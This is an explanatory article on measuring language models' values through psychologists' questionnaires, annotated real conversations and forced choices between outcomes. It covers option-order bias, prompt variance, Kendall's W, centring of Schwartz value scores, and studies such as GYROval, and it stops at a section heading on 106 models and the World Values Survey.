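# Measuring the values of language models with questionnaires, real conversations and choices between outcomes

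## Three ways of measuring a language model's values

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask them for facts and computer code, and also for advice on questions that facts alone don't settle, such as whether to report a colleague, how to deal with a difficult parent or which job to take. Any useful answer to such a question gives some considerations more weight than others. Researchers have been trying to measure which considerations models give more weight to since at least 2022, when Miotto and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, two psychological tests of personality and values.

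Researchers now measure a language model's values in three main ways. They give it questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, collect the values expressed in its replies to real users, or offer it pairs of outcomes and compute from its choices how highly it ranks each one. A value here is a consideration about what is good or important that guides judgment or choice. This definition is loose because each method makes it precise in its own way, and the resulting numbers are not interchangeable.

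### What a language model is

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next:

P(next token | text so far)

Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The pick is usually random, weighted by the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely tokens are picked. Because of sampling, the same question can get different answers on different runs. Researchers can avoid that by always taking the most probable token, but Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, that this may hide part of a model's range. For example, a model that recommends one option in six sampled runs out of ten and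 the opposite in four might appear to give the same recommendation every time.

Developers train language models in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of books, articles and websites. The result is a base model, which continues text. If it receives a request for advice, it may answer, or it may write more requests in the same style. The second stage, instruction tuning, trains the base model on human-written examples and human feedback to turn it into an assistant that answers requests. Most studies of values examine assistants because those are the models the public uses.

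### How psychologists measure values in people

Nobody can observe a person's values directly, so psychologists ask people to respond to short statements and combine the responses. Each statement or question is called an item, and what a group of items is meant to measure, such as benevolence or respect for authority, is called a construct. The best-known values questionnaires come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory has ten broad values, or 19 in a later, finer version. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* describes the 57-item form. Respondents read statements about an imaginary person, such as "It is important to her to care for nature", and rate how similar they are to that person from 1 (not at all like me) to 6 (very much like me). A respondent's score on a value is the average of their ratings for its items.

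Schwartz (2022) lists six features that all values share. They are beliefs tied to feeling, they refer to desirable goals, they hold across situations, and they serve as standards for judging actions and people. Each person also ranks them by importance, and their relative importance guides action, since almost any act serves some values and works against others. This matters for measurement because a person who gives every value the same rating hasn't shown which ones they would sacrifice in a conflict.

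A useful score needs to be both reliable and valid. Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or changes irrelevant details. Psychologists check it with reworded versions of a test, or with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who rate one item in a group highly also tend to rate the others highly. For the 57-item questionnaire, alpha ranged from 0.59 (humility) to 0.87 (care for nature). Validity is how well a score measures what it is meant to measure, including whether it predicts behaviour. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, a respondent who ticks 5 on every line gets the same scores each time, but those scores don't measure the respondent's values.

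People trust human value scores because psychologists have checked them against other things, including self-reported behaviour. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz and colleagues tested the 19-value version of his theory on 6,059 people in ten countries. They found that the values were statistically distinct and that each correlated in its own way with outside variables. Data from 82 countries support the older ten-value theory, according to *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012). In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (2019), Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues asked 703 people how often they had done each of 209 ordinary things, and related the answers to their value scores. They then prompted another 374 people seven times a day for a week to report what they had just been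 doing and which values had mattered to them while doing it. Both studies found sensible links between values and behaviour, though both relied on self-reports.

The link between value scores and behaviour is stronger for some values than for others. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) found that people's scores for tradition and for stimulation (the taste for novelty and excitement) relate strongly to the behaviours that express those values. Scores for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence relate to behaviour only marginally. Bardi and Schwartz attribute the difference to social norms. When everybody expects a certain behaviour, people do it whatever their own priorities, so their scores predict little. Instruction tuning may well weaken the link in a similar way, because it pushes all assistants toward considerate replies.

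### Why the human evidence does not carry over

All of this evidence comes from people. It shows that a person who scores higher on tradition than her neighbour tends to do more traditional things, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of a language model that arrives at the same answers by a different process. Applying it to a model would require what Ye and colleagues call construct equivalence, meaning that "benevolence" is the same thing in a model as in a person. They compare this to a problem in cross-cultural psychology, where a test written in one culture is used in another before anyone has checked that its concepts exist there.

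A model's questionnaire answers may not reflect its values. The model may have seen the questionnaire in its training text, along with articles explaining how to score it. Some models favour whichever option is labelled "A", and some give high (or low) ratings to nearly everything. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested 17 models on sexism, racism and morality questionnaires. The answers were acceptably stable when the researchers reworded items slightly, but much less stable when they reversed the order of the answer options, which has little or no effect on people.

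Even standard statistics are hard to apply to language models. Cronbach's alpha needs a sample of different respondents, and it is unclear whether one model is one respondent or many. Some researchers treat the model as a population and create a sample with persona prompts, which tell the model to answer as a particular kind of person. Jung and colleagues treat each model as an individual and omit alpha because, they argue, nobody knows how to construct a proper sample of models. Neither choice is obviously right. With persona prompts, the result may depend on which personas the researchers wrote.

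None of this shows that questionnaire scores for models are meaningless. It means that researchers have to establish their meaning afresh.

### One job offer, three measurements

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to accept a job that pays a third more but is six hours by train from her parents and sister. The assistant replies that the money would clear her debts, that her parents are getting older and she might regret the distance, and that before deciding she could ask the employer about working from home one week a month. What does this model value?

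A researcher using a questionnaire would have the model rate portraits of imaginary people instead of looking at the exchange. *Beyond stone and timber*, a study of how people see historic buildings, describes the 21-item form of Schwartz's questionnaire. Two items measure achievement, one of them beginning "Being very successful is important to them", and two measure benevolence, including one about helping the people around them. If the model gives the benevolence portraits a 6 and a 5 and the achievement portraits a 4 and a 3, it scores 5.5 on benevolence and 3.5 on achievement. This gap is a weak basis for predicting that the model will lean toward family when the woman asks, because no item mentions parents, distance or salaries, and "the people around them" could as easily be the new colleagues. Benevolence and achievement are also among the values that Bardi and Schwartz found to be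 only marginally linked to behaviour in humans, so the prediction would be weak even for a person.

Researchers who study conversations would start from the reply. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, opens with a similar case, in which a student asks for career advice and the assistant has to balance financial security, personal fulfilment and family expectations. The researchers had a language model read each conversation and list the values in the assistant's replies as short labels. For the job offer, the list might read "financial security", "family bonds" and "personal agency", the last because the reply gives the woman something to negotiate. One list is of little use, but Huang and colleagues analysed hundreds of thousands of conversations, found 3,307 distinct values, and counted how often each appeared.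 Such a count captures considerations that no questionnaire author thought of. However, it depends on what users ask, and it doesn't show which consideration the reply favoured, because a reply that mentions family only to set it aside could get the same label as one that puts family first.

For a utility study, the researchers would turn the dilemma into two outcomes, say "she takes the job and sees her family twice a year" and "she stays near her family on her present salary". They would ask the model many times which it prefers, presenting the two in both orders, and would also pair each outcome with many unrelated ones. From the model's choices they would compute a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher for outcomes the model picks more often. This puts both outcomes on a common scale, which the other two methods don't do. However, the researchers can't tell from the utilities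 why the model prefers an outcome. A model that picks staying 70% of the time may be favouring family, caution or the option with less upheaval.

The usual format is also a forced choice, in which the model cannot abstain or call the two options equal. In its reply to the woman, the model chose neither option and said, in effect, that the answer depends. Models often decline to choose when they are allowed to. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to choose between pairs of abstract values and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". The share of such answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models.

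### Stated, revealed and expressed

Economists have long distinguished what people say they prefer from what their choices imply. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applies this distinction to language models. A model's stated preference is its answer to a general question about values, such as whether family or income matters more. Its revealed preference is the one implied by its choices in concrete situations, such as the advice it gives to many people deciding between the two.

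A model's stated values can differ greatly from the values its choices of action reflect. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet choose between named values, and then between actions in detailed dilemmas. For both models, privacy ranked 14th of 16 when they chose between named values, but first when the researchers ranked values by the actions chosen.

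Gu and colleagues told a model that it controlled a trolley heading for five people and asked whether it would switch the track. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that such a choice doesn't reveal the model's preferences, because it is still hypothetical and the answer has no consequences. In their own experiments, the model has to carry out the task it picks. By that standard, the best-known utility study, by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), measured stated preferences, because its models only compared descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty.

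The objection is fair, but the stricter test is of limited use for questions like the woman's, because a chatbot cannot take the job. It can choose whether to answer her or somebody else, and Wang and colleagues found that models would rather explain a concept than give relationship advice. That choice has a real consequence, but it doesn't show how a model weighs family against salary. For values of that sort, the broader sense of "revealed" is the workable one, though the situations are usually invented.

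An expressed value is one that an annotator, usually another language model, finds stated or implied in a reply. This definition covers both sides of the older distinction between stated and revealed preferences. Huang and colleagues cite the economists' theory of revealed preference and count values that a reply implies by steering the user one way or framing the options in a certain way, but they also count values that the reply states outright. Whether the annotator lists "family bonds" for the job offer depends partly on the reply and partly on how the annotator interprets it.

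### What a score describes

A score such as 5.5 on benevolence describes the answers that a particular model gave to particular prompts under particular settings. When Ye and colleagues use the word "construct" for a model, they mean a systematic pattern in its responses and make no claim about an underlying psychological state. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) takes the same research as a reason to treat outputs as evidence of underlying priorities. The two positions are compatible if the score is read first as a description of the answers, and whether a stable disposition produced them is treated as a further empirical question.

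In studying people, Skimina and colleagues separate value traits, or what matters to a person in general, from value states, or what matters to that person in one situation. Someone who values benevolence does not always act on it, so the trait shows only in a pattern over many occasions. A model with a comparable disposition toward family ties should rank them in about the same place when researchers reword the question or reverse the options, and its advice about family should lean the same way as its ratings. Researchers can test these predictions. So far, results on whether the rankings stay consistent are mixed and vary with the model, the topic and the wording of the prompt.

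Even consistent results would not show where a model's values come from. Ye and colleagues describe work by Han and colleagues (2025), who looked inside models and found that values learned in training and values prompted by an instruction rely on partly different internal components. Two identical scores on benevolence can therefore have different causes, and a new prompt might change one score but not the other.

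## How a questionnaire is given to a language model

A language model only continues text, so to give it a questionnaire, a researcher has to turn each item into a prompt, decide what counts as an answer, and convert the answers into a score. Each of these decisions can change the result, sometimes by nearly as much as the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring models.

### From an item to a score

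Suppose a researcher wants to measure how much weight a model gives to family ties. She might write this prompt:

```
Choose the answer that comes closest to your view of the statement.

Statement: People should live near their ageing parents,
even if they earn less by doing so.

A. Strongly disagree
B. Disagree
C. Neither agree nor disagree
D. Agree
E. Strongly agree

You must choose one answer. Reply with the letter only.
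```

The last line is there to make the model pick an option. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, put 62 questions from the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs, to nine models. When they left out the demand to pick an option, the models returned valid labels too rarely for the results to be analysed.

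The researcher counts "Strongly disagree" as 1 and "Strongly agree" as 5. She runs the prompt ten times and gets seven Ds and three Es, an average of 4.3. She then reverses the options, so that A means "Strongly agree", and runs it ten more times. She gets four Bs ("Agree"), four Cs, and two replies in which the model writes that it has no personal views. She sets those two aside, and the other eight average 3.5. The item's score is the average of the two orders, 3.9. Averaging the orders, instead of pooling all 18 answers, gives each the same weight even though the reversed order lost two answers.

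A second item might read "Where their parents live should not affect which job people take". Agreement here counts against family ties, so she subtracts the average rating from 6. If the model averages 2.5, the item contributes 3.5, and the score for family ties is the mean of 3.9 and 3.5, or 3.7. (Schwartz's questionnaires add another step, centring, which subtracts the respondent's average rating over all items.)

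Questionnaires can help detect a respondent who agrees with everything by including some items that express a value and others that express its opposite. People who rate one kind highly tend to rate the other low. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. The correlation between ratings of the two kinds of item was positive for models (+0.61 to +0.81) and negative for people (-0.69 to -0.82). If all the items had been worded in the same direction, the models' tendency to agree would have looked like a strong value.

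The number of items in a prompt also affects a model's answers. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* compared personality scores from prompts with one question and prompts with ten. The scores differed in every model tested. The study attributes this to social desirability, since a prompt with more questions is easier to identify as a personality test. A model's earlier answers can also influence its later ones. Asking one item per prompt avoids both problems, though a model may still detect what a single item is testing.

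### Reading the answer

The simplest way to read an answer is to let the model write it and have software search the text for an option label. Small models often add an explanation, so the search has to handle the extra text. On a sample they labelled by hand, Rupprecht and colleagues found that a carefully written search pattern extracted every answer correctly, while language models used for the same task were right 77% to 97.5% of the time.

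The other way is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to "A", "B" and so on as the next token, without having it write an answer. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls this the de facto standard. Suppose the model gives the five letters in the prompt above probabilities of 0.01, 0.04, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.10. These add up to 0.80, so the researcher divides each by 0.80 and uses the results as weights to get an average rating of 3.8. A single run gives the whole distribution, with no sampling noise.

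However, the division hides the missing 0.20 of probability, which may belong to the first word of a refusal. The first token can also differ from the answer the model would have gone on to write. For many commercial models, the probabilities aren't available, or only the highest few are.

Researchers usually drop refusals, as in the example. This does little harm when refusals are rare and evenly spread. In GYROval, 1.8% of the English answers were unusable, most of them blank or garbled, and replacing them with the model's most common answer to the same item hardly affected the results. But the unusable answers were concentrated in a few models. Three models from the Russian company Yandex each gave no usable answer to 11 scenarios, so their scores are based on a slightly shorter questionnaire.

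Offering "Don't know" makes refusals easier to count, but it can also change the other answers. Removing that option changed the answers of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, the two steadiest models in Rupprecht and colleagues' study, on about a quarter of the questions, though a single different answer in 25 runs was enough to count as a change. Forcing a choice can also change answers substantially, as Röttger and colleagues found when they retested the Political Compass with open-ended answers.

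### The label and position of an option

Models often favour an option because of its letter or its place in the list. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, showed this with knowledge questions, where the right answers are known. They took 1,000 questions and made each of A, B, C and D correct 250 times. Llama-30B, an early open model from Meta, chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. GPT-3.5 favoured C.

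To find out whether the option's letter or its position caused the imbalance, they first shuffled the letters, so that "B" might label the third option. For GPT-3.5, their measure of imbalance fell only from 5.5 to 5.1. When they removed the letters, it fell to 1.0. The letter was therefore the main cause for GPT-3.5, though some other models still favoured certain positions without letters.

The direction of the bias varies between studies. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that all 43 of their models favoured the label "A". All nine of Rupprecht and colleagues' models chose the same answer more often when it came last, one of them about 20 times as often. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) had models judge similarity and found biases for both order and label. Columbia Business School's summary of their work (2025)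 describes a consistent preference for the first option. No standard correction can fit all of these results, so researchers have to balance out the bias separately for every model.

Asking the model to treat the options fairly doesn't reduce its bias toward some of them. Zheng and colleagues added a note that the options were in random order and should get fair consideration, and the imbalance in GPT-3.5's answers rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1. Brucks and Toubia also found no benefit.

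What does help is rotating the options. With four options, the researcher runs four prompts, moving each option along one place, so that every option appears once under every letter. The corrected probability of an option is the average over the *n* orders:

P(option) = (1/n) × Σ P(letter attached to that option in each order)

Rating scales are harder to shuffle because a list like "Agree, Strongly disagree, Neither" reads oddly. Researchers usually reverse the order instead. This puts each end of the scale first once, but on a five-point scale the middle option is labeled C both times. A model that tends to choose C whatever it stands for will therefore look moderate in either order.

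Correcting for answer order can remove most of the pattern in a model's answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave models 25 questions from the US census bureau's American Community Survey, on topics such as sex, income and health insurance. With the answers in their usual order, models appeared to differ. Once they averaged over many orders, base models gave nearly equal probability to every answer, whatever the question. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but even GPT-4, whose answers were closest to the American public's, was nearer to the census than to equal probabilities on only 6 of the 25 questions.

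Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that in opinion surveys, including the World Values Survey, models tended to look most similar to whichever social groups had the most evenly spread answers. An apparent match with moderate or low-income Americans may therefore be due more to how those groups' answers are spread than to anything particular to the model. These results come from older models, and current ones would have to be tested to find out whether the biases remain and how large they are.

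### Wording, language and role

*The Generation Gap* (2024) asked models World Values Survey questions using eight different prompts, and the answers were inconsistent on 56.3% of the questions. Most changes were small. On 95.5% of questions, more than half the answers fell on the same option or one next to it. The answers are therefore more reliable for telling agreement from disagreement than for comparing two models that differ by half a point.

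Even typing errors in a question can change a model's answer. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), they significantly changed the answers of Meta's Llama 2 13B, though reversing the order of the options changed them far more.

The remedy is to ask each question in several wordings, average the answers and report how much they differ. According to Didenko and colleagues, Brucks and Toubia removed the bias in GPT-4 only by averaging over all 32 versions of their prompt. Crainic, Yee and Koh go further in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* and list every defensible combination of prompt, persona, temperature and other settings. For six models and three questions from an American election survey, there were 2,592 combinations. If a study reports only one combination, readers can't see that the researchers chose it from many.

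Psychologists validated the original sentences, so a paraphrase may measure something slightly different. When Nguyen and Ahmad, whom Didenko and colleagues cite, restored the original wording of their least stable item, its ratio of noise to signal fell from 1.45 to 0.95. But a model is more likely to have seen the original wording in its training text.

The language of the questionnaire and the model's role can also change the score. In an earlier study by Didenko and colleagues, the same model often differed more between languages than different models did within one language. A model may also answer differently when it advises somebody than when it acts for them. It is better to report a separate score for each language and role, because these are partly real differences in behaviour and an average may hide what a reader wants to know.

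### Why more samples are not enough

Running a prompt 40 times seems like a thorough way to measure a model, but it only removes the randomness of sampling. If the wording pushes the answer up by half a point, all 40 runs contain that half point. With *k* prompts and *n* samples of each, the variance of the average score is roughly

σ²(prompt)/k + σ²(sampling)/(k × n)

where σ²(prompt) is the variance between prompts and σ²(sampling) is the variance between repeated answers to one prompt. Suppose these are 0.36 and 0.16 on the five-point scale. One prompt run 40 times gives a typical error of 0.60, and eight prompts run five times each give 0.22, for the same 40 runs. Real data show the same thing. In an analysis by Žatuchin that Didenko and colleagues describe, going from one repeat to 20 raised a coefficient of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365.

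The opposite mistake is to vary the prompt but take only one answer to each version. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises robustness studies for doing this at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, because this reduces its range of answers to one. Output can vary even at temperature 0. Didenko and colleagues cite a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different replies.

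Repeated answers to the same item are also not independent, so counting each one separately overstates how much information they carry. Most models in GYROval answered 225 scenarios 30 times each, for a total of 6,750 answers, but the answers to any one scenario were almost always the same. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + ρ(n − 1), where *n* is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same item. With the median ρ of 0.985, the 6,750 answers carry about as much information as 228 independent ones, or roughly one per scenario.

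Counting repeated answers to the same scenario as independent can produce false findings. Didenko and colleagues compared English and Russian answers for eleven models on two scales, which makes 22 comparisons. When they counted every answer separately, 11 differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but none were when they counted scenarios instead. The scenario is the right unit because the question is whether the difference would hold for new scenarios, and repeating the old ones doesn't test that.

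### Measuring whether a ranking holds

A score may change with the prompt while the order of the models stays the same. Kendall's W measures this agreement between rankings, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). Suppose three wordings of a questionnaire rank four models like this:

| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
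| R | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The average sum is 7.5. The squared distances from it are 12.25, 2.25, 0.25 and 20.25, which add up to 35. If all three wordings had agreed, the sums would have been 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the squared distances would have added up to 45. W is 35/45, or 0.78. For *m* rankings of *n* models without ties, the general formula is W = 12S/(m²(n³ − n)), where S is the total of the squared distances.

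W should be compared with its average for random rankings, which is 1/m for m rankings. A W of 0.5 is therefore the average expected by chance with two rankings, but it would show real agreement with seven. W also depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if one wording lowered every model's score by a full point.

### GYROval

GYROval scores models on two cultural scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed from the World Values Survey. One runs from sacred to secular values, the other from obedience to emancipative values such as autonomy and equality. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios and three experts screened them. Each scenario describes a situation and two reasonable courses of action, and the model must pick one. A model's score is the share of its choices on the secular or emancipative side, from 0 to 1.

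The scenarios cover seven themes, such as family and work, and four roles: the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf, or judges somebody else's behaviour. Twenty models answered in English at temperature 0. Eleven of them also answered in Russian and, separately, at the temperature their developers recommend. Didenko and colleagues then ranked the models under each condition and computed W:

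| What changed | Rankings compared | W expected by chance | W, emancipative scale | W, secular scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Theme | 7 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Language | 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

All eight values of W are clearly above chance, and Didenko and colleagues conclude that models keep their rank order. That is fair for temperature and language but too strong for role, where a W of 0.51 across four rankings means that the average correlation between pairs of rankings is only 0.35. Part of the disagreement comes from the design, because each role has its own scenarios, and even perfectly stable models would have reached only about 0.56. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both scales, but T-Lite, a Russian model, moved from 19th to 4th on the emancipative scale.

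The scores themselves varied a lot with the model's role and the theme. Averaged over all models and both scales, the share of secular or emancipative choices was 0.57 when the model acted as an agent and 0.80 when it judged other people. That gap of 0.23 is not much smaller than the gap of 0.29 between the highest- and lowest-scoring models. The share varied almost as much by theme, from 0.55 for science to 0.76 for family. Some of this variation may again reflect the different scenarios.

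GYROval also always presented the options in the same order, and the secular or emancipative one came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automated check could identify it. A model that consistently preferred the second option would score high under every condition. Its rank would then look stable because of option order, which W cannot detect. Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot found no substantial order effects, but the records don't show how many items or models it covered. They plan to repeat part of the study with both orders. They also used only one prompt template, so their results don't show whether rewording the prompt would change the ranking.

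### What one published score is good for

Didenko and colleagues reviewed fourteen instruments for measuring the values or cultural leanings of language models, and found that only three reported statistics on the reliability of their own value scores. For one of the three, a study of political tests, Rozado gave each test ten times and reported how much the results varied. By contrast, Dokić and colleagues asked each World Values Survey question once.

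A single score is most useful for comparing models that answered the same items in the same format, and even then mainly for distinguishing the top of the list from the bottom. It can also show a change between two versions of a model if the change is larger than the differences in score between wordings. It can't show which of two models in the middle of the list is more emancipative, and it shouldn't be compared with a score from a paper that used different prompts.

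The family-ties score of 3.7 came from two items, each given in one wording and two option orders. It supports the claim that the model leaned slightly toward family in its answers to those prompts. To claim that the model values family more than another model does, the researcher would need to give both models several wordings and find a gap between the models larger than the variation across wordings. To compare the model with people, the researcher would need human answers to the same items and some evidence that the items measure the same thing in people and in the model.

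## Schwartz value surveys

Many people have answered Schwartz's questionnaires, including 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups in one dataset, so researchers can compare a model's answers with theirs. The questionnaires are also based on a theory of which values go together and which conflict, so researchers can check whether a model's answers fit together the way a person's do.

### Ten values in a circle

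Schwartz's theory distinguishes ten basic values by the motivation behind each one and sorts them into four higher-order groups:

| Group | Value | Motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |
| | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| | Hedonism | Pleasure and enjoyment |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success through competence |
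| | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability |
| | Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules |
| | Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| | Universalism | Tolerance, justice and care for all people and nature |

The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so universalism, in the last row, is next to self-direction, in the first. Neighbouring values are compatible. For example, moving abroad alone serves both self-direction and stimulation. Values on opposite sides conflict, so the same move may work against security and tradition. The theory therefore predicts that people who rate stimulation highly will tend to rate self-direction highly too, and conformity low. Psychologists have found this pattern in hundreds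 of samples.

People across societies also largely agree on which values matter most. They rank benevolence (caring for people close to them) high and power (dominating others) low. A model that ranks benevolence above power therefore matches most people.

The refined theory splits some of the original ten values and adds two, humility and face (protecting one's public image), for a total of 19. For example, it divides universalism into concern for justice, care for nature, and tolerance. The circle stays the same, and researchers can merge the 19 scores back into the ten.

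### Four questionnaires

Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, presents four instruments:

| Questionnaire | Items | What the respondent rates | Scale | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) | 57 | Named values, as guiding principles in life | -1 to 7 | 10 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40) | 40 | Similarity to a described person | 1 to 6 | 10 |
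| PVQ-21 | 21 | Similarity to a described person | 1 to 6 | 10 |
| PVQ-RR | 57 | Similarity to a described person | 1 to 6 | 19 |

The SVS is the most direct because it names each value, such as social power, and respondents rate its importance from -1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The portrait questionnaires describe people without naming the value. For example, one power item describes a man who likes to be in charge and wants other people to do what he tells them.

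Two of the questionnaires have 57 items, so a "57-item Schwartz survey" could be either. The European Social Survey prints the PVQ-21 scale in reverse, with 1 for "very much like me", so researchers have to flip those ratings before scoring. The same ratings can also be scored in different ways. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) used the SVS to check whether models had adopted cultural personas, and scored it on seven orientations that Schwartz devised for cultures, such as hierarchy and harmony.

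Some portraits don't suit a language model. One tradition item describes a man who tries hard to do what his religion requires, and one security item is about the safety of the man's country. A model has no religion or country, so it may give these items low ratings for that reason alone.

### Centred scores

Centring corrects for respondents who give high ratings to almost everything:

centred score for a value = mean rating of its items − mean rating of all items

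Suppose a model's ratings average 4.2 over the whole questionnaire, 5.5 over the benevolence items and 2.5 over the power items. Its centred scores are 5.5 − 4.2 = +1.3 for benevolence and 2.5 − 4.2 = −1.7 for power. A second model that rates every item one point lower has an overall mean of 3.2 and the same centred scores.

Centred scores therefore show only relative priority. The +1.3 means the model rated benevolence above its own average. It doesn't show that benevolence matters a lot to the model, or that it matters more to this model than to one that scored +0.9. Centring also can't remove the effect of the scale's upper limit. If a model's ratings average 5.6 on a scale that stops at 6, none of its centred scores can be higher than +0.4.

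Lowering the rating of one value raises the centred scores of all the others. On the PVQ-RR, each of the 19 values has three items. If a model lowers its ratings for achievement and the two kinds of power from 4 to 1, its overall mean falls by 9/19, or 0.47, and the centred scores of the other 16 values all rise by 0.47. The model will look more benevolent even though its ratings of the benevolence portraits haven't changed.

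Centring lowers the correlations between values, because a respondent's scores can't all be above that respondent's own average. Schwartz's manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), specifies which analyses should use centred scores.

### Early results

*Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues, 2024) examined assistants including ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, because people were starting to use them for mental health support. The assistants gave high priority to universalism and benevolence and low priority to power. Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have had much the same priorities.

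A ranking like this doesn't test the circle. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* with GPT-4, Gemini Pro and four open models. They gave each model the whole PVQ-RR in one prompt, 300 times for each of five kinds of prompt, and computed how strongly each pair of values correlated across the runs. They then used multidimensional scaling, which places strongly correlated values close together on a flat map, and compared the result with the map for people.

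With the questionnaire's ordinary instructions, the models' answers did not resemble those of a human population. Rozen and colleagues added a "value anchor", an instruction to answer as a person who holds a particular value, such as protecting the environment from pollution. With these anchors, both the ranking of the values and their circular arrangement were close to the human ones. The anchors came from a different questionnaire, so the models couldn't simply match the wording.

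The anchored result is good evidence that models know how human values relate to each other. To answer as an environmentalist, a model has to infer that such a person probably also favours tolerance and cares less about wealth. But the differences between the runs came from the researchers' instructions, so the result doesn't show that the model's own priorities form a circle. The failure with ordinary instructions doesn't show that they don't, because correlations require respondents who differ, and 300 runs of one model with the same prompt may hardly differ.

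*Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) repeated the finding. When told to hold particular values, all the models reproduced the human correlations well, and larger or generally more capable models were not consistently better at it. The match improved when the researchers assigned values in proportions taken from human data. But giving no value instruction worked best for simulating people without a dominant value.

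Predicting a particular person's answers is harder. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people texted a chatbot for a month, and an AI then predicted their PVQ-RR answers from the conversations. The predictions matched the participants' answers moderately well, but overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition.

### Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) gave the PVQ-40 to Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT 4o and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. He expected DeepSeek to give more weight to self-transcendence and less to self-enhancement than the two American models, in line with common descriptions of Chinese culture as collectivist.

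He analysed the ratings with an ordinal regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a higher rating. The regression has a separate term for each model, which works much like centring. This adjustment mattered because ChatGPT gave the highest average ratings in all four groups of values. The odds of a higher rating were about 3.5 times as high for self-transcendence items as for openness items. DeepSeek did not differ clearly from the other two models on self-transcendence, so the first prediction failed.

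The results supported the second prediction, but the estimate is imprecise. DeepSeek rated self-enhancement lower than its other ratings would suggest, with a coefficient of −2.08 (95% interval −5.28 to −0.096). The best estimate is that the odds fell to about an eighth, but the interval runs from almost no reduction to a nearly 200-fold one. Segerer also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to confirm a difference in the expected direction.

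Even if the difference is real, it may have little to do with Chinese culture. In response to an item about success and impressing others, DeepSeek replied that, as an AI, it has no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini also said it had no personal desire to impress anyone, but it chose "a little like me" because its developers and users judge its performance. The two answers seem to differ less in ambition than in whether they treat a question about ambition as applicable to a chatbot. Segerer suggests that DeepSeek's low scores may reflect a design choice about how an AI should present itself. After centring, those low ratings would also make DeepSeek's other values look more important, as in the 0.47 example.

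*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gives another reason to doubt the cultural explanation. It compared American and Chinese models with people in both countries, using two other questionnaires, and concluded that American values persist in the Chinese models.

Three models are also too few to separate a country's influence from a developer's. A larger study could use the SVS alongside the portraits, because a model can rate achievement as an important principle without rating itself as similar to an ambitious man.

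### 106 models and the World Values Survey

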